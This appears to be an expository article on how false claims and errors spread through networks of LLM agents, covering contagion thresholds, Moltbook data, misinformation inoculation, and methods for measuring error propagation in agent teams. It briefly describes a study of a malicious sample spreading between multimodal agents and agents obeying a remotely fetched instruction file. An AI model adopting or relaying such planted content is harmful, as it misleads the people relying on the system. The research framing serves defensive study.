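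In 2010, Damon Centola tested how network structure affects the spread of a behavior among people. More than 1,500 volunteers joined an online health community, and each received messages when their assigned contacts signed up for a forum. Some networks were clustered, meaning a person's contacts were also linked to one another, while others had random links and the same number of contacts per person. About 54% of people signed up in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, which suggests that many needed to hear from more than one contact before joining.

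### Measuring the response to each exposure

Researchers can more easily find out how agents respond, because they can put the same agent in the same situation as often as they like. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, did this with Mistral 7B, a small open model. They told the model it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement, showed it a political post, and said that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post. The model then answered yes or no to sharing the post. They repeated this 200 times for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155.

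The basic quantity is f(m, k), the chance that an agent shares at a single exposure when m of its k contacts have shared. f was close to zero when few contacts had shared and close to one when all had, whereas in simple contagion it would be the same for every m.

In their simulations, an agent that declines gets another chance each time one more contact shares. The chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is therefore

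F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Suppose an agent has three contacts, and its chances of sharing at the three exposures are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The probability that it has shared is then 0.2 after one exposure, 0.6 after two and 0.96 after three. Baumann and Starnini prove that this is equivalent to giving the agent a hidden threshold at the start. Here the threshold is one contact with probability 0.2, two with probability 0.4 and three with probability 0.36, and the agent never shares with probability 0.04.

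To get from one agent to a whole network, they use an existing theory of cascades. Let s be the share of agents that start with the post (the seeds), and q the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that ends up sharing. Then

q = s + (1 − s) × A(q)

where A(q) is the chance that a non-seed agent at the end of a link shares, if each of its other contacts shares with probability q. A computer starts with q at zero, works out the right-hand side, puts the result back in and repeats until q stops changing. The theory assumes that an agent's contacts are mostly not linked to one another.

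Baumann and Starnini compared the theory with full simulations, in which the model made every decision for 1,000 agents. They used a sparse random network with two contacts per agent on average, a denser one with five, and a network in which most agents had three to five contacts but a few hubs had far more. The table gives the chance of sharing after one contact has shared, and the theory's estimate of the share of seeds needed for the post to reach half the network:

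| Post | One of two contacts has shared | One of three has | Seeds needed, sparse | Seeds needed, denser | Seeds needed, with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 0.69 | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Migration must be limited." | 0.41 | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.04 | 0.02 | over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

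On the denser network, the full simulations needed between 5.9% and 20.6% seeds, depending on the post, almost exactly as the theory predicts. With hubs, they needed 5.6% to 14.7%, slightly more than predicted. The largest gap was for the gun post on the sparse network, where the simulations needed about 3% instead of the predicted 1.6%. Baumann and Starnini attribute deviations near tipping points to the limited size of the networks.

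### A growth factor of 0.79 and a post that reaches 73%

The paper also calculates a number very close to R, the average number of agents that a new sharer prompts to share, counting only agents that need just one contact who has shared. For the gun post on the sparse network, this number is 0.79. By the usual reading of R, a value below 1 means the post should fade.

With 1.6% of agents as seeds, the formula for advertising campaigns, seeds / (1 − R), gives a final reach of about 8%. The true figure under simple contagion would be somewhat higher, since seeds can set off more agents than later sharers do. The cascade theory gives 73%, because once enough agents have shared, others begin to see two or three sharers at once, and the R of 0.79 doesn't count those agents. An R below one still means that a single wrong agent is unlikely to start a large cascade, but a large cascade may be likely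 when several agents start with the same error.

### Why a test in one group doesn't carry over

An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. An agent that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share a post shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction of contacts sharing was 20% in both cases, so it doesn't determine the agent's response by itself, and neither does the number of sharers.

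Adoption measured in a single test group can be a poor guide to how far a claim will spread through a network. Baumann and Starnini took the responses of an agent with 155 contacts and applied them to every agent in the network. When they matched agents by the fraction of contacts that had shared, every post took over every network from the smallest seed they tried, 0.5%. When they matched by the number of contacts that had shared, the posts hardly spread. The same measurements gave opposite forecasts, both mostly wrong. Averaging the responses over all the group sizes in a network did better, but the predicted reach was still wrong by 14 percentage points on average, and by up to 36 on the network with hubs.

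I would be careful not to read too much into the successful predictions. Each decision was a separate query that contained only the post and the two numbers. The simulated agents had no memory and read no arguments, so f described them completely and a good match is unsurprising. But the police post spread slightly earlier than its measured responses implied, which is puzzling because the agents received the same prompts in both cases.

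The study also covers only one model, one prompt and four slogans. Sharing a slogan to win attention is a different decision from accepting a sales figure. An agent with access to the accounts might reject the figure however many others repeated it, or it might take the repetition as confirmation. The method could show which, but it would take many queries. Baumann and Starnini needed about two million for each post.

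### The shape of the network

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to agree on a word. Two agents meet, each picks one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. To simulate up to 100,000 agents without calling a model for every choice, the researchers used tables of how often four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, pick each word given each possible memory.

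With three of the four models, agents reached agreement fastest when every agent could meet every other, and slowest when each had only four fixed contacts. In one case, the slower arrangement took twelve times as long. Hubs settled a little earlier than other agents, but only because they had far more meetings.

The researchers then let a population settle on one word and added agents that always used the other. On the network with the largest hubs, the median share of these agents needed to overturn the settled word was 3% when they occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. A figure such as "5% of agents are wrong" is therefore of little use for judging the danger unless we know where those agents are in the network.

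Most of the models were easier to overturn on a network than in a population where any two agents could meet, so a test in one big group chat could make a system look safer than it is. The exception was Llama, which was harder to overturn on a network when the added agents promoted the word it favored less.

Passaro and colleagues also found that, for one pair of words, Llama agents always reached agreement when each kept the same four contacts, but never when the contacts were reshuffled before every meeting. Since each agent had four contacts in both versions, a growth factor R calculated from the number of contacts would be the same. The difference came from meeting the same partners repeatedly.

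Choosing a word differs from believing a claim because neither word is true or false, and the agents gain by agreeing. Agents that check facts shouldn't be rewarded for matching their neighbours, though a team that decides by consensus may reward agreement in a similar way.

### What the reply trees on Moltbook count

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents write posts in topic communities, and other agents comment on the posts or on one another's comments. Each post has a tree of replies, so researchers can count replies per comment as Luo and colleagues counted reposts on Weibo.

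*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) measures replies over Moltbook's first three and a half days, which produced 115,031 comments. Posts received 7.7 direct replies on average, but comments received only 0.07, and 93.5% of comments received none. If every reply were a new case, the reproduction number R would be 0.07 after the first generation.

The pattern lasted through the eight months covered by *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which collected 19.6 million comments from Moltbook. In discussions with 25 to 99 comments, the longest chain of replies had a median length of three. Larger discussions were wider but hardly deeper. A discussion with four times as many comments was only about 15% deeper, whereas it would be about twice as deep if each comment drew one reply on average. The analysis of reply chains leaves out discussions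 with 100 or more comments, which were rare but held 62% of all comments, so it can't rule out long chains there.

The 0.07 is the closest these studies come to a reproduction number, but it counts replies, not agents that adopt a claim. A reply can reject a claim or ignore it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used a program that classifies arguments and found that 64.6% of comments neither supported nor disputed the post they answered.

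Reply trees also miss the spread of a claim when agents read it and repeat it somewhere else. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) traced six themes that had attracted press attention, including talk of machine consciousness and a joke religion about crustaceans. On average, 91% of the messages on these themes were new posts. Each new post starts its own reply tree, even if its author got the idea from another agent.

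Counting copies gives a very different answer. In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates, and the most common text appeared 2,623 times. If the first appearance is treated as the source of all the others, one message caused 2,622 more. The same few days of data therefore give 0.07 or 2,622, depending on what counts as a case, and neither figure shows that an agent came to believe anything.

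Few replies don't necessarily mean that agents lack interest. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, found that in the first week, comments tended to get a reply within seconds or not at all. Eziz points out that the site's ranking of posts, its moderation or the agents' run schedules could each produce this pattern. If agents never see older comments, the low reply count reflects their limited exposure and doesn't measure how easily they adopt a claim.

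### Do negative posts breed negative replies?

One study measures whether a property of a message carries over to its replies. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, had a program label 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive:

| Message | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
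|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

When the researchers shuffled the labels among the replies, 19.6% of replies to negative messages were negative. The actual replies to negative messages were therefore about 10 percentage points more likely to be negative than chance would explain.

Shuffling is a weaker baseline than the one Becker and colleagues used, because it also breaks the link between a reply and its topic. An agent commenting on a post about stolen passwords might write something negative even if the post was cheerful. So the 10 points probably overstate how much the message's tone influences the reply. Ben Chaabane and colleagues acknowledge that reply links show association, not cause.

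Even taken at face value, the figures are far below the level needed for an outbreak. With 0.07 replies per comment, 29.7% of them negative, a negative comment leads to about 0.02 negative replies. The reply rate and the negative share come from different periods, but at that negative share, comments would need more than three replies each for one negative comment to lead to another. Negative posts drew 3.6 times as many comments as neutral posts, but most of those comments were neutral or positive.

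The mood might have spread through new posts instead. The researchers checked whether the tone of one day's posts predicted the tone of the next day's comments better than it predicted the tone of the same day's comments. It didn't, as the correlation was 0.54 for the next day and 0.55 for the same day. This is weak evidence against slow spread, since events that last several days would also make neighbouring days alike.

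### Who was writing?

An estimate of how agents influence one another is of little use if people wrote the messages or told the agents to post them. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts. If one person tells 88 accounts to promote a coin, the posts look like a claim that spread from agent to agent, even though they all have the same source.

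Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones. Moltbook agents wake at set intervals, so Li assumed that regular gaps between posts indicate an agent running by itself and that irregular gaps indicate a person stepping in. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

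I don't think these shares are reliable. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts only when it finds something interesting would have irregular gaps without any human help. Li's main check is a 44-hour shutdown, after which all accounts had to log in again. But the paper reports at one point that human-run accounts returned first and at another that autonomous agents did.

The evidence of automated flooding is stronger. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all on one day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Over the longer period, De Marzo and colleagues removed 0.8% of posts because they considered them flooded with spam. Those posts held about half of all the comments they had stored.

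Moltbook itself was another common source, because its agents fetched an instruction file from the site every 30 minutes and followed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that a redesign of this file in March 2026 halved the number of posts per day. An observer who hadn't seen the file might have concluded that agents were posting less because they were copying one another.

De Marzo and colleagues warn that misinformation on Moltbook would face no epidemic threshold and could reach everyone through hubs. They didn't test this prediction, which rests on a well-known result about very uneven networks that assumes simple contagion. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations, the network with hubs did have a threshold: posts needed about 6% to 15% of agents as seeds. If agents on Moltbook respond to numbers in the same way as the simulated agents, a false claim from one account would usually fail to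 spread, though one person posting it from 88 accounts might spread it much further.

### What a log must contain

The operators of a private system can avoid most of these problems by keeping the right records. The tracing tool built by Seyedghorban and colleagues covers much of what they need. It gives every run, agent step and message an identifier, notes the sender and recipient, and logs each call to a tool or model. To trace claims, operators need some further records:

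| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Each message, at sending and again at receipt | Finding messages that never arrived |
| The full text given to the model at every step | Counting exposures, including those that led to nothing |
| The author and version of each shared document, memory entry and instruction file | Separating common exposure from spread between agents |
| The results of tool calls | Finding errors that came from outside the system |
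| Instructions from people, and the owner of each agent | Recognising agents that act on one person's orders |
| The model and its version | Comparing agents that are likely to make the same mistakes |

The full text of messages matters for tracing claims because agents rewrite what they read. By default, a tracing tool may keep only a short preview of a message and a hash, a code calculated from its text. Identical messages have the same hash, but changing "$48 million" to "$48m" produces a completely different one, so comparing hashes would have found Moltbook's duplicates but none of the paraphrases.

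Logs should also cover places where nobody expects agents to meet. In 2026, thousands of agents began leaving one another notes on a small public wiki. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses the record, which shows what each agent could see but not what it read.

With these records, operators can check whether a claim spreads by simple or complex contagion. Suppose 1,000 agents read the claim from one source and 50 adopt it. Of the other 950, 200 later read it from a second source and 80 adopt it. The adoption rate is 5% after the first source and 40% after the second, so an R estimated only from agents with one source would badly understate the danger. Operators could not calculate these rates from a log of only the 130 adoptions, because they also need to count the agents that read the claim without adopting it.

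Agents that hear a claim twice may differ from the rest, perhaps because they work on its topic. To test whether the second source made the difference, operators can rerun those 200 cases from the log without the second message.

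## Can a share of careful agents protect the rest?

A few careful agents might protect the others, as vaccinated people protect the unvaccinated, which would be faster and cheaper than making every agent check every claim. A simple formula gives the number of careful agents needed, but some of its assumptions fail for copies of one model.

### The threshold and its assumptions

The herd immunity threshold applies here too. If a share H of agents always reject the error, R falls to R × (1 − H), which is below one when H > 1 − 1/R. At R = 1.2, just over one agent in six must be careful to bring R below one.

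The formula assumes that:

- careful agents occupy random places in the network
- whether one agent resists an error is independent of whether another does
- resistance is complete and lasts as long as the error circulates
- being careful doesn't itself cause errors

If careful agents reject the error with probability e, their share of the population must exceed (1 − 1/R) / e to protect the rest. At R = 1.2, this threshold is a third if they catch half of the errors they receive, compared with a sixth if they catch all of them.

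### Agents that check and forget

The model by Niu and colleagues allows for resistance that wears off. If agents check a claim in advance at rate v and lose the correction at rate w (φ and ω in the earlier table), the protected share settles at v / (v + w). The error fades if

v / (v + w) > 1 − 1/R

which is the same as v / w > R − 1. At R = 1.2, v must be more than a fifth of w. If a correction lasts ten hours on average, an unprotected agent has to check the claim within 50 hours on average. If it lasts only one hour, the agent has five.

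Protection also takes time to build up. In the ten-hour example, if no agent has checked the claim at the start, only about 2% hold the correction after an hour. Many agent runs finish sooner than that, so the long-run share is a poor guide to how well they are protected.

A more basic problem is that an agent has to make these checks before the claim arrives. It can look up last year's sales before it reads the research notes, but it can't check in advance for every false statement another agent might make. Checking claims as they arrive is more practical, and in this model it lowers the adoption probability and therefore R itself.

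### One manager or six workers

The position of the careful agents can matter more than their number. In the earlier example of a manager with ten workers, each worker adopts an error from the manager with probability 0.5. If the manager now adopts an error from each worker with probability 0.4, then R = √(10 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 1.41.

The formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/1.41, or 29% of agents. But protecting only the manager, which is 9% of the agents, brings R to zero, because every loop runs through the manager. A developer who protects only workers needs to protect six of the ten to bring R below one, because leaving five unprotected gives an R of √(5 × 0.5 × 0.4), which is exactly one.

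The 29% threshold is an average over possible placements, and it can mislead a developer who picks agents at random. It amounts to just over three of the eleven agents, so picking four passes it. There is a 36% chance that the four include the manager, which makes R zero. In the other 64% of cases, six workers remain unprotected and R is 1.10, still above one.

R also hides what protecting the manager fails to do:

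| Protected agents | R | Others misled by an error that starts with the manager | Others misled by an error that starts with an unprotected worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Manager | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Six workers | 0.89 | 2 | 1.0 |

A manager that rejects its workers' errors can make its own, and those still mislead five workers on average. Whether to protect the manager or the workers therefore depends on where errors usually start.

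Researchers have begun to treat the placement of safeguards as a separate problem. *Network Prebunking Problem* (2025) is about choosing which members of a social network to warn about misinformation. For systems of AI agents, Niu and colleagues leave open how best to divide a fixed number of checks.

### Herd immunity to misinformation

The idea that people could acquire herd immunity to falsehoods comes from research on prebunking, which means warning people about misinformation before they see it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* describes the usual method, psychological inoculation, as a warning that someone may try to mislead you, combined with a refutation in advance. An inoculation can address a single false claim or a general technique such as emotional manipulation.

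Rai, Sharma and Meena (2025), in *IPSR Model*, add prebunked people to an epidemic model. In their main example, R is 2.5 without prebunking, so perfect protection would have to cover 60% of people to stop the spread. Their prebunked people still become spreaders at a tenth of the usual rate, which raises the threshold to 67%. In another example, they become spreaders at half the usual rate, and even prebunking everyone would not stop the spread, because R would still be 1.25.

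Forgetting works as it does for agents, so the long-run prebunked share again depends on the ratio of two rates. For that share to reach 67%, people would have to receive prebunking at twice the rate they forget it. In the main example they receive it at half the rate they forget it, so only a third are protected in the long run, though prebunking still makes the outbreak smaller. All these rates are assumptions, because Rai and colleagues had no real-world data to fit.

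The best-known claim of herd immunity also rests on a simulation. In *Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks*, Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) simulated 1,000 citizens who hear from honest or biased broadcasters and from one another. They compared giving no training to resist misinformation, training 60% of citizens at the start, and training 20% in each of three sessions. Training led citizens to reject more misleading messages, especially when it came early, and they seldom rejected accurate ones. The researchers call this "proof in principle" that herd immunity is achievable, but acknowledge that training 60% of people is probably optimistic.

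That conclusion seems too strong. The simulation used only one level of coverage, 60%, so it can't locate a threshold. The broadcasters also address everyone directly, so an untrained citizen hears the false message however many others have had the training. Herd immunity means that untrained people are safer because those around them are immune, but the main results combine trained and untrained citizens, so they don't show whether the untrained ones were safer.

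The simulated training also looks too effective. It raises a citizen's sensitivity to signs of misinformation by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a figure based on a measured effect of 0.3 standard deviations. But the random variation in each simulated judgement has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the increase is 1.2 standard deviations, about four times the measured effect.

### What warnings do outside simulations

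Inoculation does seem to help people recognise manipulation when someone asks them to look for it. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues developed five short videos about manipulation techniques (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). YouTube users who saw one as an advertisement became better at spotting the technique it described in headlines.

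There is only weak evidence that inoculation makes people share less misinformation, which is what matters for spread. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, showed the video about emotional language to people scrolling through a simulated feed. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts in only one of four experiments, by a modest 0.16 standard deviations. Every post in that experiment was artificial and related to emotional manipulation. Sharing did not fall when the experiments used real tweets, or artificial posts that covered other techniques too.

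A field trial on Twitter also found no change, although it could easily have missed one. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) targeted 967,640 users with either the same video or an unrelated one. In the first of their two studies, about 0.47% of the links that each group posted led to unreliable sites. But Twitter showed the videos to only about 7.5% of the intended users, so if the video had cut such links by a tenth among those who saw it, the group's total would have fallen by less than 1%.

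Protection also fades. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of this video decays within 48 hours. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* cites a study of a 15-minute game whose benefits were gone after two months, though they lasted three months when players took repeated tests. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* links the loss to forgetting, which reminders can slow. At R = 2, people would need a new warning each time the last one wore off, which would be every two days if protection lasted two days.

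Warnings may also make people doubt what is true. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, tips for spotting false news, and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people. In the United States and Poland, most versions of these interventions lowered belief in both false and true claims. In Hong Kong, neither effect was statistically significant. In the United States, both effects had disappeared a week later.

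Whether inoculation has the same side effect is disputed. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) had 150 Indian participants play a game in which they spread misinformation. Afterwards, the players were no better at telling true headlines from false ones, and no more suspicious in general. In most of the earlier experiments the paper reviews, however, players had become more suspicious of all headlines.

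Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos did improve discrimination. According to a passage quoted in Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*, they did so "without inducing response bias", meaning without general distrust. Two members of the team helped to develop the videos, but their dataset is by far the larger. It probably settles that inoculation helps people when they are rating headlines, but it doesn't show whether inoculation changes what they share.

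Nobody has observed a population threshold in any of this work. To find one, researchers would have to warn a different share of people in each of many separate communities, then check whether a false claim stopped spreading among those who weren't warned. The existing experiments compare people who saw a warning with people who didn't, or the same people before and after, and neither design can show that a warning protects anyone else. People who volunteer for a warning also wouldn't be a random sample. In *Inoculation hesitancy* (Johnson and Madsen, 2024), participants thought others would benefit from inoculation more than they would themselves.

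### Copies of one model resist the same errors

People differ in what they fall for, but copies of one model often fall for the same things. Suppose that R would be 1.8 without any resistance, and that each agent resists half of all errors, which is above the 44% threshold. If each agent resists a different, random half, R is 0.9 and the system is safe. If all the agents resist the same half, the average R is still 0.9, but those errors don't spread and the rest spread with an R of 1.8. In a large population that mixes at random, an error that no agent resists would reach about 73% of agents if it didn't die out early.

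The six copies of Grok in Niu and colleagues' experiment came close to this extreme because they all followed the same rule. Under that rule, every exposed copy would have adopted the wrong answer if all six had held the least reliable source.

Mixing models may not help much. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* reports an R of 1.22 for six copies of GPT-5.3, 1.01 for Qwen3.8-Max and 0.92 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A mixed group with two copies of each had an R of 1.08, slightly above the average of the three. This is weak evidence, since the paper's R isn't a count of adoptions. Giving agents different evidence probably makes them more independent than mixing models does. An approving agent that can open the company's accounts can catch a wrong sales figure even if it is a copy of the agent that wrote the figure.

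Agents can also lose their protection all at once. The share v / (v + w) assumes that they forget at different times, but restarting a whole system can clear every agent's working memory together, and R then returns to its unprotected value. One way to avoid this is to put a one-sentence warning in the permanent instructions, which a model receives again at every call. The warning doesn't fade the way a person's memory of a video does, but it doesn't correct any particular claim.

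### When careful agents make mistakes

Vaccinated people don't infect others with the vaccine's mistakes, but a careful agent can reject a true claim or certify a false one. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* tests how much this matters. Its defence checks claims against outside evidence, gives less weight to unreliable agents and temporarily excludes the worst. In one test, a random share of the checks gave the wrong result:

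| Checks that were wrong | R | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 7.2% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 8.6% |
| 20% | 0.97 | 10.1% |
| 30% | 1.07 | 11.9% |
| 40% | 1.18 | 14.2% |
| No defence at all | 1.08 | 11.8% |

The defence did not help when 30% of checks were wrong, and it did harm when 40% were. Random mistakes may also be a mild test, because a checker built on the same model as the agents would tend to miss the errors they are inclined to adopt.

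Even a good checker rejects many true claims, because most claims are true. Of the claims the paper could classify, 77,293 were supported and 5,540 were false. A checker that caught 94% of the false claims and wrongly rejected 4% of the supported ones would block about 5,200 false claims and 3,100 true ones, so 37% of the claims it blocked would be true.

When the researchers excluded agents more readily, an average of about two of the six were inactive. The share of false claims fell from 7.2% to 6.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 84.1%. With the standard defence, the team used only 10% more tokens than without it.

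### The missing experiment

None of this work varies the share of careful agents. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* varies the number of agents, the strength of the attack and the quality of the checks, but its defence always covers the whole system. Becker and colleagues varied how many agents had read something false, not how many were careful.

The closest experiment is in *Cowpox* (2025), which varies the number of protective agents from 0 to 16 in a system of agents that handle both images and text. But it tests a deliberate attack rather than a model's error. Agents pass a malicious sample to one another, and the protective agents release a cure that spreads in the same way. The cure can reach agents that nobody set out to protect, so the starting number of protective agents is not a herd threshold.

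No experiment from 2025 or 2026 has tested a herd threshold for ordinary errors among AI agents. To test for one, researchers could plant the same errors in repeated runs, giving checking tools to no agents in the first run, a tenth in the second, a fifth in the third and so on. They should count accepted errors only among agents without the tools, because agents with them would accept fewer even if they protected nobody else. They would need to try many different errors, since copies of the same model may all resist one error and all accept the next, and to compare giving the tools to random agents with giving them to the most widely read ones. They would also need hundreds of agents, because even Niu and colleagues' simulations of 32 agents showed no sharp change at R = 1.

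## How can a risk be tested that no single agent shows?

Planting an error and following it works only if the failure begins with an error. Suppose the company's sales really did rise from $32 million to $40 million, but only because it bought a competitor that sells $8 million of goods a year. A footnote in the accounts explains the purchase. The research agent, whose task is to copy two totals, copies them correctly. The calculation agent correctly works out growth of 25%, the drafting agent reports it, and the approving agent confirms that the report matches the notes. Each agent would pass a test of its own task, but a reader of the report will think the original business is growing.

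This is a system-level risk, a failure that depends on how agents interact and that tests of each agent alone do not show. Every statement in the report is true, so there are no errors from which to calculate a reproduction number.

Agents can also fail together because of what they share. Suppose ten agents each pick one of two services at random, and each service can handle five requests. If every agent draws its own random number, the requests split fairly evenly and about 8.8 succeed on average. If all ten receive the same number and follow the same rule, they all pick the same service and only five succeed. In both cases, each agent picks each service half the time, so no test of one agent could distinguish the two systems.

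*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar experiment with groups of nine agents. Its two conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in whether the agents in a group had the same random number or different ones. Two of the models chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but their groups' results differed markedly.

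### Calculating a team's response from its agents' responses

Yu and colleagues call their method of adding up the routes an error can take REPA, for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents. It uses measurements of each agent to calculate how strongly the team will react to an error.

Yu and colleagues run each question twice, with and without a planted error. A judging model then compares the two versions of every agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 in each of four channels: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and relevance to the task. The scores measure how much the content changed, so replacing one false statement with another still counts as a change.

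From these pairs, REPA estimates two tables of numbers for each agent. Table A describes how changes in the material an agent reads alter its combined input. Table M describes how a change in that input alters its output. The prediction for an agent is

change in output = M × A × changes in what the agent reads

With one channel, A and M contain ordinary numbers. Suppose a planted error changes the research agent's notes by 0.5. The calculation agent reads only those notes. If its A is 0.8 and its M is 1.2, its input changes by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and its output by 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. The drafting agent reads the calculations with a weight of 0.5 and the notes with a weight of 0.3, so its input changes by 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.39. If its M is 0.9, its output changes by about 0.35. The same calculation continues to the final report, using predicted changes at every step after the first.

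Separating A and M helps a developer decide what to repair. It shows whether an agent was safe because little of the error reached it (a low A) or because it resisted the error it received (a low M).

Yu and colleagues compared REPA with three simpler methods that predict the final change directly from the planted one. The ranges cover three Qwen models:

| Method | Rank correlation with measured response | Mean absolute error |
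|---|---|---|
| One multiplier for all channels | 0.04 to 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| One multiplier per channel | 0.09 to 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.28 |
| Direct regression, allowing channels to affect one another | 0.36 to 0.58 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| REPA | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

REPA ranks test conditions much better than it predicts the size of the response. Its average rank correlation is 0.84, against 0.47 for direct regression, but its errors are only slightly smaller than those of direct regression. An average error of 0.22 to 0.24 is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

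The same contrast appears in ErrPropBench-10, the researchers' benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten settings. For questions about DNA, the rank correlation was 0.93 and the average error was 0.02. For photosynthesis, the correlation was still 0.82, but the average error was 0.39. A developer could trust the ranking in both settings, but the predicted sizes only for DNA.

REPA's lead in ranking may come partly from using information about where the error enters. Each direct regression combines all the entry points and predicts the same response for any of them. The entry point matters a great deal. When all the agents that read the shared input received a factual error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average over six workflows, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. A direct regression fitted separately for each kind of exposure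 would be a stronger baseline.

The loss of 2 to 4 points is the closest of these figures to the effect of one agent's error on a team, and it is small. The larger losses come from common exposure, so they don't measure spread. The effect of common exposure also varied by workflow. With Qwen2.5-14B, the oldest of the three models, it cut accuracy from 38% to 8% when all the agents exchanged messages in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow with feedback.

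### Can the judge be trusted?

REPA depends entirely on the judging model's scores. To check such scores, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each grade 200 pairs of outputs using two differently worded prompts. They measured how closely cheaper models matched the combined grades. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which they chose as their main judge, had a concordance of 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucination, where 1 would mean identical grades. Concordance is stricter than correlation because it is reduced when a judge ranks every case correctly but always grades too low.

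This check compares models with other models, so it would miss a mistake they all share. It also doesn't cover the scores behind the 0.84, which came from an older procedure. In that procedure, the judge was given a description of the planted error and told not to treat it as evidence. The description might still have led the judge to score every agent's text in a similar way, which would make the team look more predictable than it is. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the newer audit does not validate the older measurements.

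They recommend about 100 measurements per agent. In their test, the spread of the estimates at 100 measurements was 19% to 24% of the spread at five. The expected figure for any average is 22%, the square root of 5/100, so the estimates improved at the usual rate. At 150 measurements, the spread was 16% to 19% of the spread at five. The test used a simple measure of how many sentences two texts had in common, though, and the judge's scores may need more or fewer measurements.

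The method can help find a faulty agent. Yu and colleagues disabled the functions of selected agents, which cut the teams' accuracy from about 32% to 17%. They then ran a related calculation backwards, comparing each faulty run with a healthy one to find the agent whose inputs didn't explain its decline. Restoring only that agent's instructions brought accuracy back to 31%.

However, developers can't yet use REPA to predict how a team of agents would behave before they build it. Yu and colleagues measured agents in one workflow, then predicted their behavior on new questions in that same workflow, not in a different arrangement. REPA's multipliers also assume that doubling the change in an input doubles the change in the output, which would be wrong for an agent that ignores a claim from one source but believes it from two.

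REPA would miss the misleading growth figure because nobody planted an error there, and REPA predicts no change when the planted change is zero.

### Two very different error factors

A developer can find such failures by giving the same job to a team of agents and to a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* for 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents, with the same tools and about the same number of tokens for each. They report two "error amplification" factors that differ greatly.

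The task-level factor compares how often the team and the single agent fail:

task-level factor = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

The trace-level factor is an estimate, from the tokens in the record of each run, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. The table calculates the task-level factor from the average success rates in the paper:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Task-level factor | Trace-level factor |
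|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents, outputs joined together | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Manager and workers | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Manager and workers who also talk to one another | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the task-level factor, but going by the averages, it is close to 1 for three of the four teams.

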